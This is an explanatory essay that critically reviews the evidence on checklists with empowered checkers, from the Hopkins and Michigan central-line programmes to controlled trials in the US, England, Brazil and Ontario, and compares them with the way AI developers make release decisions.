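# Checklists with independent checkers, from central-line infections to AI release decisions

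## The central-line checklist and the question it raises for AI releases

In risky work, a checklist with an independent checker is a safety arrangement in which one person does the task or makes the decision and another confirms each step against a short written list. Pilots have used checklists since the 1930s. The best-known medical example dates from 2001, when a surgical intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore let nurses stop a doctor who skipped a step while inserting a central line, and bloodstream infections in the unit fell close to zero. Companies that build large AI models face a similar decision each time they release one. They have steps to complete first and are under pressure to proceed, and most of the people who check the steps work for the company. Whether the hospital result applies to AI releases depends on details that popular accounts tend to omit.

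### Lines and infections

A central line is a tube that doctors place in a large vein in the neck, chest or groin to give drugs or fluids or to draw blood, according to *Central Line-associated Bloodstream Infections*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The tube also gives bacteria a way into the blood. Gawande (2007), a surgeon writing in *The New Yorker*, described a patient of his who was recovering from liver failure when, on the eleventh day, his fever spiked and his blood pressure fell. The team took two more days to work out that all his lines were infected. He survived, but he spent two months in hospital and lost his business and his home.

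Hospitals track central-line infections per 1,000 catheter-days. They divide the number of bloodstream infections by the total days that patients had a central line, then multiply by 1,000. The Hopkins staff counted the patients who had a line at midnight, and counted a patient with several lines only once. So a unit with ten such patients every night for sixty nights has 600 catheter-days, and three infections in that time make a rate of 5.

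*Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues, 2004), the published study of the Hopkins work, uses an average rate of 5.3 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in American intensive care. At 15 million catheter-days a year, that comes to about 80,000 infections. The paper's often-repeated figure of "as many as 28,000" deaths is based on the top of its range for the share of infections that kill the patient, 35 per cent. Its central estimate of 18 per cent gives about 14,000 deaths.

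### Five steps and a right to interrupt

Peter Pronovost, a critical-care specialist at Hopkins, wrote out on a sheet of plain paper what a doctor should do when putting in a line:

1. Wash hands with soap.
2. Clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic.
3. Put sterile drapes over the whole patient.
4. Wear a mask, hat, sterile gown and gloves.
5. Put a sterile dressing over the site once the line is in.

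Pronovost selected the items on his checklist from steps that every doctor already knew. Practice guidelines often run to hundreds of pages, he said in *Iconoclast or bridge builder?* (2008), an interview in a newsletter on infection control, and a busy clinician cannot use them at the bedside. He chose items by the strength of the evidence, the size of the effect and how hard each would be to put into practice. On whether they were the right five, he said, "Well, who the heck knows, to be quite honest?" The list later changed, and the version the interview gives for a later programme in Michigan leaves out the dressing and tells doctors to avoid the groin and to remove lines that a patient no longer needs.

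In November 2001 nurses in the unit began watching doctors insert lines and marking each step. According to the study, they watched 26 procedures over two weeks without the doctors' knowledge; Gawande says they watched for a month. Doctors completed every step in 16 of the 26 procedures (62 per cent), which is the source of Gawande's statement that they skipped at least one step in more than a third of patients. In all ten of the others, doctors did not clean their hands. Four of the ten also lacked proper draping, and two lacked the full hat, mask and gown. Doctors wore sterile gloves in all 26.

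In December the unit gave nurses the right to stop the procedure, except in emergencies. The rule was aimed at residents, the doctors in training who put in lines on the unit, so it was narrower than popular accounts suggest. If a resident would not correct a fault, the nurse was to page the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. In the first month nurses had to intervene in 12 of 38 procedures.

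Neither the nurses nor the doctors liked the idea at first. In The New York Times' *Wash Your Hands?*, Pronovost said "you would have thought I started World War III". Nurses said that policing doctors was not their job, and they expected doctors to lash out at them. Doctors said that being corrected in public would make them look ignorant. Pronovost noticed that they were objecting because of rank and that nobody disputed the evidence. He asked the nurses how they could watch a doctor start with unwashed hands and keep silent, and he told them, in front of the doctors, to page him at any hour if anyone gave them trouble. By his account, nobody ever did. Nurses told Berenholtz and colleagues that they felt more comfortable stepping in because the form had set an expectation and an unpleasant scene was less likely.

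Accounts differ slightly on who granted the authority. Gawande writes that Pronovost's team persuaded the hospital administration to authorise the nurses. According to the study, the leaders of the intensive care unit authorised them, and the hospital's infection-control department required administrators to support the project and find the resources. In both accounts the nurses had senior backing from the start. The rule was also easier to enforce than it would have been a few years before. The checklist and the right to stop were the last of five changes that began in 1999, and an earlier change had put all the supplies on one cart, so doctors no longer had to collect them from eight different places.

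### What Gawande added

Gawande, who was not an author of the study, brought the work to the general public in a 2007 profile of Pronovost. The article also told the story of a Boeing bomber that crashed on a 1935 test flight because an expert pilot forgot to release a lock on the controls. Test pilots then wrote a checklist, and the aircraft flew 1.8 million miles without an accident. Gawande's *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009) retold both stories and extended the idea to surgery, where he and his colleagues tried a two-minute checklist in eight hospitals. *Checking Everything Off Except the Resistance to Change*, Knowledge at Wharton's review of the book, fairly describes him as the method's analyst and advocate rather than its originator.

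The book does add an account of how checklists can shift power. At Columbus Children's Hospital, the director of surgical administration had nurses lay a small metal tent over the scalpel before each operation. The surgeon could not cut until the nurse had confirmed the checks and lifted the tent. Gawande wrote that even a modest checklist "had the effect of distributing power". In NHPR's *Atul Gawande's 'Checklist' For Surgery Success* (2010), he said that people who had said their names aloud before an operation were more likely to speak up later if they saw a problem.

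He also wrote that Michigan's results came "all because of a stupid little checklist", and this became the popular account. Pronovost helped to correct it in August 2009, when he and three colleagues, led by the sociologist Charles Bosk, published a commentary in *The Lancet* which complained that press reports had oversimplified the Michigan programme. Nichols, in *Reality Check for Checklists*, quotes their answer to what a simple checklist can achieve as "on its own, not much". In Penn Today's *Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study*, Bosk gave the example of a 17-year-old girl who died in 2003 after surgeons transplanted an organ of the wrong blood type, although checklists for blood type were in place.

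### Checkers, stops and overrides

The Hopkins arrangement contains most of the parts that any such scheme needs. The bedside nurse was the *checker*, the person who confirms that each item was done but does not make the decision being checked. The resident was the *decision-maker*. The nurse had *stop authority*, a recognised right to halt the procedure until the resident had done the missing item. Gawande points out that nurses had always nudged doctors, and one once body-checked him for using too few drapes. But they had not been certain that it was their place to do so.

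An *override* is a decision by someone more senior to go ahead despite a checker's stop. At Hopkins, that would have meant an attending physician telling the nurse to let the resident carry on, which Pronovost had promised would not happen. Reports of overrides have come from a different hospital task, telling the government about infections. CDC and the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, issued a joint notice after hearing that some hospitals had used review processes to overrule infection-control staff who had decided to report an infection. The agencies had no evidence that the practice was widespread.

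### Lapses and motivated judgement

A *lapse* is a step left out through forgetting, haste or habit by someone who thinks it should be done. A resident who forgets to wash his hands, for example, agrees with the rule and has nothing to gain by breaking it. He is in a hurry, and when the nurse reminds him, he goes to the sink. Gawande observes in his book that people also fall into the habit of skipping steps they remember, because most of the time those steps turn up nothing.

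*Motivated judgement* means reading the evidence in favour of the outcome one already wants. Pronovost saw it in New Jersey, where hospitals began publishing their infection rates while he was working with them. He said in the 2008 interview that in many cases the talk among chief executives moved from "doing good to looking good", and that some of them argued that a particular infection was not really an infection. Motivated judgement is hard to catch because the definitions leave room for that argument, and in a given case the executive may be right. It also shades into deliberate gaming. The joint notice describes staff who order urine cultures for newly admitted patients with no symptoms, so that the hospital can later blame an infection on something the patient brought in.

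Both failures have a counterpart in an AI release. A lapse could happen if a team ran its full set of safety tests on a model in March, engineers then retrained the model twice to fix a fault, and the company shipped the last version without rerunning the tests. Everyone would agree that the tests should cover the version customers get. A checker with a list would catch the lapse in a minute by comparing the version number that was tested with the one about to ship.

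Now suppose the team does run the tests, and the model scores slightly above the level at which the company said it would add protections. Someone who wants the release on schedule can say the testers were unusually skilled, or the questions overlapped with textbook material. Either may be true, but nobody would have looked for these explanations if the score had been slightly below that level. Reminding this person of the rule won't help, because he remembers it and thinks he has followed it.

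Checklists are clearly suited to preventing lapses. Whether they help against motivated judgement is less clear, though Gawande's book offers some suggestive examples from finance. Mohnish Pabrai, who ran a $500 million portfolio, found that when an investment excited him, he latched on to confirming evidence and dismissed the rest. A fellow investor, Guy Spier, called this state "cocaine brain". Pabrai wrote a checklist of about seventy items, drawn from past mistakes. Another investor, whom Gawande calls Cook, had a checklist item that required his team to read the fine print of a company's stock disclosures. Through this check, he discovered that the senior officers of a company he was keen on had quietly sold all their shares.

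The item worked because it reduced part of a judgement to whether someone had read a document. Cook still had to decide what the sale meant, and he had every reason to get it right because he would have borne the loss. When Gawande asked whether he was fooling himself, Cook answered "Maybe," and his fund does not publish its results.

### How a developer decides on a release

Large AI developers follow roughly similar steps before a release, though the order and names differ. During training or soon after it, a testing team measures what the model can do, focusing on abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. The team also checks how the model behaves, such as whether it deceives its users. It compares the results with the levels set in the company's *safety framework*, the published rules on testing, required safeguards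 and who makes the decisions. If the model reaches one of those levels, engineers train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for misuse and protect the model's files against theft. Other staff then try to break these safeguards.

Someone writes all this up in a report. An internal reviewer or committee reads it, may send it back for more work, and makes a recommendation. One or more executives then approve the release or hold it. The board of directors or one of its committees oversees the process from a distance, often after the fact. By then the company's employees may have been using the model for weeks, which is called *internal deployment*.

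Some questions in an AI release decision are as factual as whether a doctor washed their hands, such as whether the tests covered the final version and whether the reviewer has seen the full results. Others are less clear-cut, and the largest, whether the safeguards are good enough, is entirely a matter of judgement. Halting a release can also set a company back weeks while its competitors ship, whereas nurses needed two or three minutes for the Hopkins form.

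### The person the checker would page

The Hopkins nurses depended on the hospital for their pay and still stopped doctors, so depending on a company for pay does not by itself prevent staff from checking it. The nurses were independent only in that they were not the ones putting in the line. People who outranked the resident wanted the steps followed and had said so in advance. In Michigan, senior executives went further. When they found that fewer than a third of the intensive care units stocked chlorhexidine soap, they got it supplied to all of them within weeks.

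An employee who wants to halt an AI release also has to appeal to superiors, who may be the people being checked, since they may set the launch date and sign the approval. Executives don't want to ship an untested version by accident, so on lapses like that they and the checker want the same thing, as at Hopkins. Their interests may conflict when a score is just above the line. In that case the executive has his own results at stake, which makes him more like the New Jersey hospital chief than like Pronovost with his pager. It is unclear whether a checker's right to stop a release is worth anything if she has to appeal to the executive she has just stopped.

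## Before-and-after studies of the central-line protocol

Most of the evidence for the Hopkins arrangement comes from two studies that tracked infection rates before and after the change, one in Baltimore and one across Michigan. Both found large falls, but neither shows how much of the fall came from the nurses' right to stop doctors, because the hospitals introduced that right along with other changes.

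### The surgical unit and its comparison

Berenholtz and colleagues followed two intensive care units at Hopkins from January 1998 to December 2002, comparing the 16-bed surgical unit with a 15-bed unit for cardiac surgery patients. Infection-control staff counted infections in both units under the same national definitions, and both units got the staff training that began in 1999. Only the surgical unit got the supply cart, the daily question about removing lines, the checklist and the rule letting nurses stop doctors.

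In the surgical unit, the rate fell from 11.3 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the first quarter of 1998 to zero in the last quarter of 2002. In the cardiac unit, which served as the comparison, it fell 72 per cent, from 5.7 to 1.6. This seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that rates in the comparison unit "were unchanged".

The remark is fair, because those two quarters don't represent the cardiac unit well. Over the five years, the unit had 167 infections in 17,383 catheter-days, an average of 9.6 per 1,000, so its rates in the first and last quarters were both well below its average. One quarter in one unit is also a very small sample. At the unit's average of about 870 catheter-days a quarter, a rate of 5.7 means five infections and a rate of 1.6 means one or two.

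The researchers therefore fitted a trend through all twenty quarters using Poisson regression, a method for counts of rare events. They assumed that the infection rate changed by a constant percentage each quarter, but let that percentage change once, at the start of 1999, when the first of the five measures came in. Neither unit had a clear trend during 1998. From 1999 the slope in the surgical unit was −0.12, a fall of about 11 per cent a quarter. In the cardiac unit it was −0.013, a fall of about 1 per cent a quarter, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

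This comparison is much better evidence than the start and end figures. But it compares surgical patients with cardiac patients, and the authors had no measure of how sick either group was. They add that the cardiac unit later adopted the same measures "with similar results", but give no numbers.

The study provides less evidence about the nurses' interventions. Nurses had to step in during 12 of the 38 procedures in the first month. Thirty of the 38 were exchanges, in which a doctor replaces an old line by threading a new one over a wire. After that month, doctors consistently broke the guidelines in 15 to 25 per cent of procedures, which the study attributes to new residents rotating through the unit. Meanwhile, infections stayed rare, with two between January 2003 and April 2004.

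That combination is the study's best hint that the checking itself mattered. If the residents had simply learned the routine, the nurses would have had fewer and fewer missed steps to catch. But the researchers did not record which steps doctors missed after the first two weeks, or know how many procedures went ahead with no checklist filled in.

### Gawande's version of the Hopkins figures

Gawande wrote that "the ten-day line-infection rate went from eleven per cent to zero". This is the same result in different units, because 11.3 infections per 1,000 catheter-days is 1.13 per cent a day, or about 11 per cent over ten days. A patient who has a line for two days has about a fifth of that risk.

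His timing is more misleading. In the article, Pronovost's team monitors the results for a year after the nurses gain their authority. A reader would naturally take eleven per cent as the rate just before the checklist, but it is the rate in early 1998, nearly four years earlier. On the fitted trend, the surgical unit's infection rate had already fallen by almost three-quarters by the end of 2001, when the nurses had had the authority to stop procedures for only a month. But the method fits a steady decline, and a sudden drop in 2002 would also have made the whole line steeper, so the published analysis does not establish when the rate fell.

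Gawande also says the checklist prevented 43 infections and eight deaths and saved two million dollars. Berenholtz and colleagues give those figures as yearly upper estimates ("up to 43") and credit all five measures. The figures still look high. If the rate of early 1998 had continued, the unit would have had roughly 43 infections in a year, but it averaged 25 a year over the whole study.

### Michigan

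Results from one well-staffed unit where Pronovost worked prove little about ordinary hospitals. In October 2003 the Michigan Health and Hospital Association launched the Keystone ICU project, which extended the Hopkins measures to the whole state. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported the results. Of the 108 units that agreed to take part, 103 sent usable data, covering 375,757 catheter-days. They held 85 per cent of the intensive care beds in Michigan, though a few belonged to hospitals in other states.

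The median rate (that of the middle unit when all are ranked) fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months and stayed there. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 at 16 to 18 months.

The median could be zero even if infections continued, because a small unit with a low infection rate records none in most quarters. In the last of those quarters, the middle-sized unit had only 367 catheter-days. At a rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, it would average half an infection per quarter and, by chance, record none in about 60 per cent of quarters.

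The mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4, a drop of 82 per cent, but the paper's headline figure is 66 per cent. The two percentages differ because they treat small units differently. The 7.7 is an average of the units' own rates, with every unit counting equally. Suppose one unit has 3 infections in 1,000 catheter-days and another has 1 infection in 10. Their rates per 1,000 catheter-days are 3 and 100, which average 51.5, but together they had 4 infections in 1,010 catheter-days, a rate of about 4.

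Something like this happened in Michigan. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues, 2010), a later paper on the same units, reports a standard deviation of 28.9 around the starting mean of 7.7, although half of the units had rates between 0.6 and 4.8. One unit with a rate of about 215 (three infections in 14 catheter-days, for example) would be enough to produce both the mean and the standard deviation if the other 54 units averaged just under 4.

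The 66 per cent fall comes from a Poisson regression, which estimated the infection rate at 16 to 18 months to be 0.34 times the starting rate, after adjusting for hospital size and teaching status. Because the regression uses the numbers of infections and catheter-days, a unit with 14 catheter-days has very little influence on the result.

The raw counts support the lower figure. Before the project, the units reported 695 infections a year. That is between 3.5 and 4.2 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, depending on whether the total covers all 103 units or only the 55 with starting data. A fall from about 4 to 1.4 is a 65 per cent reduction.

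For a unit with 5,000 catheter-days a year, which means about 14 patients with a line on any given night, each rate converts to infections by multiplying by five:

| Starting point and result | Rate before | Rate after | Infections a year before | Infections a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the units' rates | 7.7 | 1.4 | 38.5 | 7 |
| Median unit | 2.7 | 0 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Median unit, with a 66 per cent fall | 2.7 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 4.6 |
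| All infections over all catheter-days (approximate) | 4 | 1.4 | 20 | 7 |

The last row is the most realistic. It means about 13 fewer infections a year and, if 18 per cent of infections are fatal, two or three fewer deaths. The second row is doubtful because a unit this large with a true rate of 1.4 would go a whole quarter without an infection only about one time in six.

Gawande's account of Michigan needs two corrections. In the regression, the infection rate fell by 38 per cent within the first three months and by 66 per cent only by months 16 to 18. Gawande gives the 66 per cent figure for the first three months. He also reports an estimate that the initiative saved more than 1,500 lives in its first eighteen months, but line infections cannot account for that many. Even doubling the 695 infections a year, to allow for units that sent no early data, and assuming that 35 per cent were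 fatal gives only about 730 deaths in that time. The initiative also worked on pneumonia in ventilated patients, which may explain some of the difference.

### The next eighteen months

Gains from safety projects often fade once the outside team leaves, so the 2010 follow-up is important. Ninety of the 103 units kept reporting for another 18 months, adding 300,310 catheter-days. At 34 to 36 months the mean rate was 1.1, the median was still zero, and the rate estimated by regression was 66 per cent below its starting level. With fuller data, Pronovost and colleagues also revised the estimated fall at 16 to 18 months from 66 to 62 per cent. The rate was essentially flat after the steep early decline.

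Thirteen units left because they would not pay the hospital association's fee. Their infection rates had been similar to those of the other units, so their leaving probably did not make the result look better than it was. AHRQ PSNet's *Sustaining reductions in central line-associated bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (2017), a summary of a ten-year analysis, reports that infections in the state kept falling from 2005 through 2013.

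### Everything that arrived together

The stop authority was one part of a large package:

| Measure | Hopkins surgical unit | Hopkins cardiac unit | Michigan units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback of infection rates to staff | From 1998 | From 1998 | Monthly and quarterly |
| Training in infection control | February 1999 | February 1999 | Yes |
| Cart holding all the supplies | June 1999 | No | Yes |
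| Daily question about removing lines | June 2001 | No | Yes |
| Checklist | November 2001 | No | Yes |
| Authority to stop the procedure | December 2001 | No | Yes |
| Letter asking chief executives to stock chlorhexidine | None reported | None reported | April 2004 |
| Wider programme on safety culture | None reported | None reported | Yes |

Michigan's wider programme came first. Each unit named at least one doctor and one nurse as team leaders, who took coaching calls every other week and attended statewide meetings twice a year. Units also began using a daily goals sheet to improve communication among staff. *Interventions to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, 2008) also describes a "team checkup tool" that helped senior leaders assess their own part in getting staff to comply.

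The Michigan study could not measure what the stop authority added, because no unit had everything else on the list without it. Each unit was to bring in the whole central-line package over about three months, and Pronovost and colleagues say they could not evaluate the relative importance of its parts. They also had no money to observe insertions, so nobody knows how often anyone stopped a doctor, or whether some units ever did. They write only that "providers were stopped" if they were not following the practices, and do not say who stopped them.

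The Hopkins unit introduced its measures one at a time, but the checklist and the stop authority came only a month apart. The unit had only about 1,000 catheter-days a quarter, so there were too few infections for any analysis to separate the effects of two changes made so close together. Berenholtz and colleagues accept that they might have got the same result without all five measures.

Some of the other measures could have cut infections whether or not nurses felt able to interrupt. The most obvious candidate is chlorhexidine, a better antiseptic. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 Michigan hospitals included it in the central-line kits used in their intensive care units. Six weeks after the letter to chief executives, 46 of them stocked it in the units. Gawande overstates this when he writes that every unit was supplied within weeks. Earlier removal of lines seems a weaker explanation,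 because the number of catheter-days in Michigan hardly changed.

The evidence that most challenges the case for stop authority comes from Pennsylvania. CDC's *Reduction in Central Line–Associated Bloodstream Infections Among Patients in Intensive Care Units* describes a project in 66 units in the south-west of the state. Hospitals promoted the same insertion practices, training, standard forms for recording whether doctors followed them, fuller supply kits and quarterly feedback. The report does not list any authority for nurses to stop a procedure. Between April 2001 and March 2005 the infection rate fell by 68 per cent, from 4.31 to 1.36, almost the same reduction as in Michigan.

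Infections took four years to fall this far in Pennsylvania, while Michigan got most of its fall in eighteen months. Stop authority may explain the difference in speed, but the two projects also differed in many other ways. The comparison shows that infections can fall this much without stop authority being a formal part of the programme. However, CDC had no systematic data on what each hospital did, so some Pennsylvania nurses may have been stopping doctors without a formal rule, and this may have contributed to the fall.

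### No comparison group, and a falling trend

The Michigan study had no comparison units. The researchers could not randomly assign the programme or its starting date, because every team wanted to take part and choose its own date. They also did not collect infection rates from hospitals that stayed out. Patient Care Online's *Low tech measures slash catheter related ICU infections* reports that the editorial published with the study called it quasi-experimental and rated it level B evidence, one step below the top grade.

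Infections were also falling elsewhere. In *Trends in Central Line-associated Bloodstream Infections in Intensive Care Units*, Burton, Edwards and colleagues analysed reports to the CDC from 1,766 American units between 1997 and 2007. Rates fell by about 5 per cent a year in surgical units and by 7 or 8 per cent a year in medical and mixed units. That trend would lower rates by 7 to 12 per cent over eighteen months, so it explains only a small part of the fall in Michigan.

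Burton and colleagues found no significant trend in cardiothoracic units, the type used as the comparison at Hopkins. Some of the gap between the two Hopkins units may therefore reflect a decline in surgical units everywhere. That decline cannot explain much of the gap, because the Hopkins surgical unit's rate was falling by nearly 40 per cent a year.

American Medical News (2011) reports a CDC estimate that central-line infections in US intensive care units fell from 43,000 in 2001 to 18,000 in 2009, or 58 per cent. *Preventing bloodstream infections* (2011) puts the fall at 63 per cent and credits a joint effort by states, federal agencies, hospital associations and clinicians. Because infections were falling nationally, a study that began late in that decade would have needed a comparison group far more than the Michigan study did. Later trials and an English programme modelled on Michigan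 faced this difficulty.

### Who counted the infections

The hospitals in Michigan reported their own infections. The infection-control staff who counted them were independent of the intensive care teams but worked for the same hospitals. They had to decide whether bacteria in a patient's blood came from the line or from an infection elsewhere in the body, a decision that often requires judgement. Three units also switched from their own definition to the national one when the project began, which could have raised or lowered their rates.

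Missing data are a lesser worry. Forty-eight of the 103 units supplied no starting rate, 40 of them because they began the programme immediately. But when Pronovost and colleagues analysed only the 53 units with continuous data from the start, the fall in the infection rate at 16 to 18 months was larger, at 85 per cent.

Money may have influenced reporting in later years. Michigan's largest health insurer, Blue Cross Blue Shield, paid hospitals in the first year for sending in their data, but later based the payment on how the statewide infection rate compared with CDC's national average. Staff who classed a doubtful case as something other than a line infection were then also helping their hospital to earn a bonus, although the temptation was weaker because one hospital could shift the statewide rate only slightly. It is hard to believe that misreporting produced the whole result, since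 staff across 67 hospitals would have had to leave out about two in every three infections. A smaller bias, such as one caused by hoping the programme had worked, would be very difficult to detect in these data.

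## Controlled comparisons of medical checklists

Later studies of the central-line programme included the comparison groups that the Michigan project lacked. Others tested checklists for daily ward rounds and surgery, and the results conflict. In a randomised American trial, the central-line programme cut infections by much more than the general decline, but English units still waiting to join a similar programme improved as quickly as those already in it. A daily checklist in Brazil left deaths unchanged. A surgical checklist that seemed to halve deaths in eight hospitals made little or no difference across Ontario. One possible explanation is that checkers could stop the work in some of these places but could only remind people or tick boxes in others.

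*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a retrospective analysis that compared 95 hospitals in the Michigan project with 364 others in the surrounding region. Deaths in hospital fell more in the Michigan group, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly faster. The 30-day figure is more reliable, because a hospital can lower its in-hospital deaths by discharging patients sooner.

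### A randomised trial of the central-line programme

The best evidence that the programme caused the fall comes from a trial led by David Thompson, Jill Marsteller and Bryan Sexton. It covered 45 intensive care units at 35 hospitals in 12 states, according to Medical Xpress (2012). The researchers randomised hospitals rather than patients because a unit cannot easily use a checklist for one patient and not the next. One group of hospitals started the programme in March 2007 and the other in October 2007, so the later group served as a control for seven months.

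| Group | Infections per 1,000 catheter-days in 2006 | October to December 2007 | End of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started in March 2007 | 4.48 | 1.33 | Under 1 (down 81 per cent) |
| Started in October 2007 | 2.71 | 2.16 | Under 1 (down 69 per cent) |

By the end of 2007 the rate had fallen by 70 per cent in the early group and 20 per cent in the late group. If the early group's rate had also fallen by only 20 per cent, it would have been about 3.6. The actual rate was 1.33, which is 63 per cent lower. After statistical adjustment, the researchers estimated the difference at 81 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 43 to 94 per cent).

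The weak point is that the lottery happened to give the early group a starting rate about 65 per cent higher than the late group's. If the early group's 2006 rate was high partly by chance, it would have fallen without the programme, and both estimates would be too high. But at the end of 2007 the early group's rate was 38 per cent below the late group's, a comparison that doesn't depend on the 2006 rates. By then the late group was also in its first three months of the programme, which would have narrowed the gap if the programme worked.

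Nurses in the trial probably had the right to stop a doctor. The programme came from Michigan, where the safety plan required any team member who saw a departure from the checklist to call an immediate "stop now" (Medical Xpress, 2010). The Hopkins form reproduced in AHRQ's *Central Line Insertion Care Team Checklist* requires the assistant who fills it in to notify the operator of any deviation in a critical step and "stop the procedure until corrected". Each group received the whole package or none of it, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of this right. The main results are infection rates, which do not show how often anyone stopped an insertion.

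Two later studies add less evidence. *Eliminating central line-associated bloodstream infections* (Berenholtz, Lubomski and colleagues, 2014) followed the units that joined a national version of the programme, a design much like Michigan's. *Impact of two bundles on central catheter-related bloodstream infection* (Padilla Fortunatti, 2017) did have a comparison group, in a single Chilean unit, and found 1.52 infections per 1,000 catheter-days with the new practices, compared with 3.48 without them. However, supervisors watched only half of the insertions, the groups were not equivalent, and one unit is weak evidence for a general claim.

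### England's waiting hospitals

England's National Health Service tried to repeat the Michigan result between April 2009 and March 2011, in a programme called Matching Michigan. Intensive care units joined in turn in four groups, and each group spent its first three to six months only collecting data. The order was not randomised, but the staggered start still allowed a useful test. If the programme caused the improvement, infection rates should have stayed fairly level in each group until it began the intervention, and then dropped.

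In *‘Matching Michigan’*, Bion, Richardson and colleagues analysed data from 215 of England's 223 units, covering 438,887 patient-days with a central line. The average rate in adult units was 3.7 infections per 1,000 of these patient-days in the first group at the start and 1.48 across all groups after 20 months, close to Michigan's 1.4. This 60 per cent fall would have looked like a success in a simple before-and-after study.

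The staggered start provided evidence against the programme having caused the fall in infection rates. Dixon-Woods and colleagues explain that each new group began with a rate close to the one the previous group had reached after its training. Rates did not fall faster once a group had been trained in the interventions. Infections that patients picked up before reaching intensive care fell in parallel, although the programme did nothing about those. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend in English hospitals.

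The Department of Health had made nearly the same steps national policy in 2007, and the programme's main addition was that doctors should wear hats and masks. So the waiting units were already doing most of what the programme required. Bion and colleagues tested whether training sessions, infection counts and a programme on safety culture would add anything in England, where the steps were already familiar, and could not detect that they did. This result does not show that washing hands and using chlorhexidine are useless.

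Having less room to improve than Michigan, where the average started at 7.7, does not seem enough to explain the English hospitals' results. The first English group started at 3.7, which is between the starting figures of 4.48 and 2.71 for hospitals in the American trial.

Measurement may explain part of the difference between the Michigan and English results. Michigan's organisers asked that infection-control staff from outside the intensive care unit report the rates, while English units chose who would count infections. Reviewers who rechecked English case notes mostly agreed with one another on what counted as an infection, but units varied widely in how often they took blood cultures, and a unit that takes few cultures will miss infections. Only 147 units sent data for every month.

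English units differed in whether a nurse could interrupt a doctor. Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited 17 participating units, and in one of them senior doctors encouraged the observing nurse to interrupt. Only two units consistently used a checklist while the doctor was putting in the line, and others used it as a form for auditing the procedure afterwards. So the English programme mostly did not test the Hopkins arrangement, although it was modelled on it and nearly every unit in the country had signed up.

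### A checklist read aloud in Brazil

CHECKLIST-ICU, the largest randomised trial of a checklist in intensive care, took a different approach from Hopkins. A nurse read eleven items aloud during the daily round and the team answered them. The items included whether the patient still needed the central line, whether sedation could be lighter and whether the ventilator was set to give small enough breaths. Doctors then wrote down goals for the day. A nurse reviewed the goals between three and five in the afternoon and asked the doctor on call to deal with any that were outstanding.

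The trial in Cavalcanti (2015), *A cluster randomized trial of a multifaceted quality improvement intervention*, gave the nurse no power to halt anything, but its organisers paid more attention than most to whether staff actually used the checklist. A specialist from the steering committee visited every unit to train the staff, and the organisers sent text-message reminders up to three times a week. They also contacted a unit's directors if staff were not using the checklist regularly. People who were not caring for the patients collected the data, and specialists who did not know which group a unit belonged to decided which infections came from the line.

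*Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention With Daily Round Checklists, Goal Setting* (Cavalcanti, Bozza and Machado, 2016) covered 6,761 patients in 118 units, half of which used the checklist. In the units using it, 32.9 per cent of patients died in hospital within 60 days, compared with 34.8 per cent in the others. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and for each unit's earlier death rate. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.02, where 1 means no difference, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.26.

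At a death rate of 34.8 per cent, that interval runs from roughly four percentage points fewer deaths to five points more. Cavalcanti had planned the trial to detect a drop of six points, a large effect to expect from a list that takes about five minutes to read. The units also had at most six months to change their habits.

The checklist did change some behaviour. Six of twenty secondary outcomes improved significantly, when chance alone would produce about one. Doctors used fewer central lines and urinary catheters, sedated patients less heavily and ventilated them more gently, and staff rated their teamwork and the unit's safety more highly. Central-line infections did not change significantly, which may be partly because the list covered removing lines but none of the steps for inserting them.

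A smaller American study comes closest to isolating the checker's effect. *Empiric antibiotic, mechanical ventilation, and central venous catheter duration as potential factors* (Weiss, Persell and colleagues, 2012) describes a medical intensive care unit where doctors already had a checklist for daily rounds. For one group of patients, someone also prompted the doctors face to face about items they were overlooking. Those patients spent less time on ventilators and on antibiotics given as a precaution, and after adjustment for risk, fewer of them died. The prompter therefore added something to the checklist, even without the authority to stop anyone. But the study covered one unit in one hospital, and the Brazilian trial, which Cavalcanti designed partly with this result in mind, did not reproduce the effect on deaths.

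### Surgery in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The surgical checklist that Gawande helped to develop for the World Health Organization (WHO) has 19 items. The team goes through them at three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, and check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Gawande and their colleagues published results from eight hospitals. After the checklist came in, the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent, and the share who died in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent.

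Health systems acted on this result within weeks. But the study compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, without control hospitals, and the staff knew that researchers were interested in the result. The effect is also suspiciously large. Urbach and colleagues, in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, point out that the checklist's items together could not halve deaths. By earlier estimates, even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery.

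Ontario announced that from July 2010 hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and all of them adopted one between June 2008 and September 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption and the three months after. This was a much larger test, covering more than 215,000 operations. Deaths within 30 days or in hospital fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. Complications fell from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

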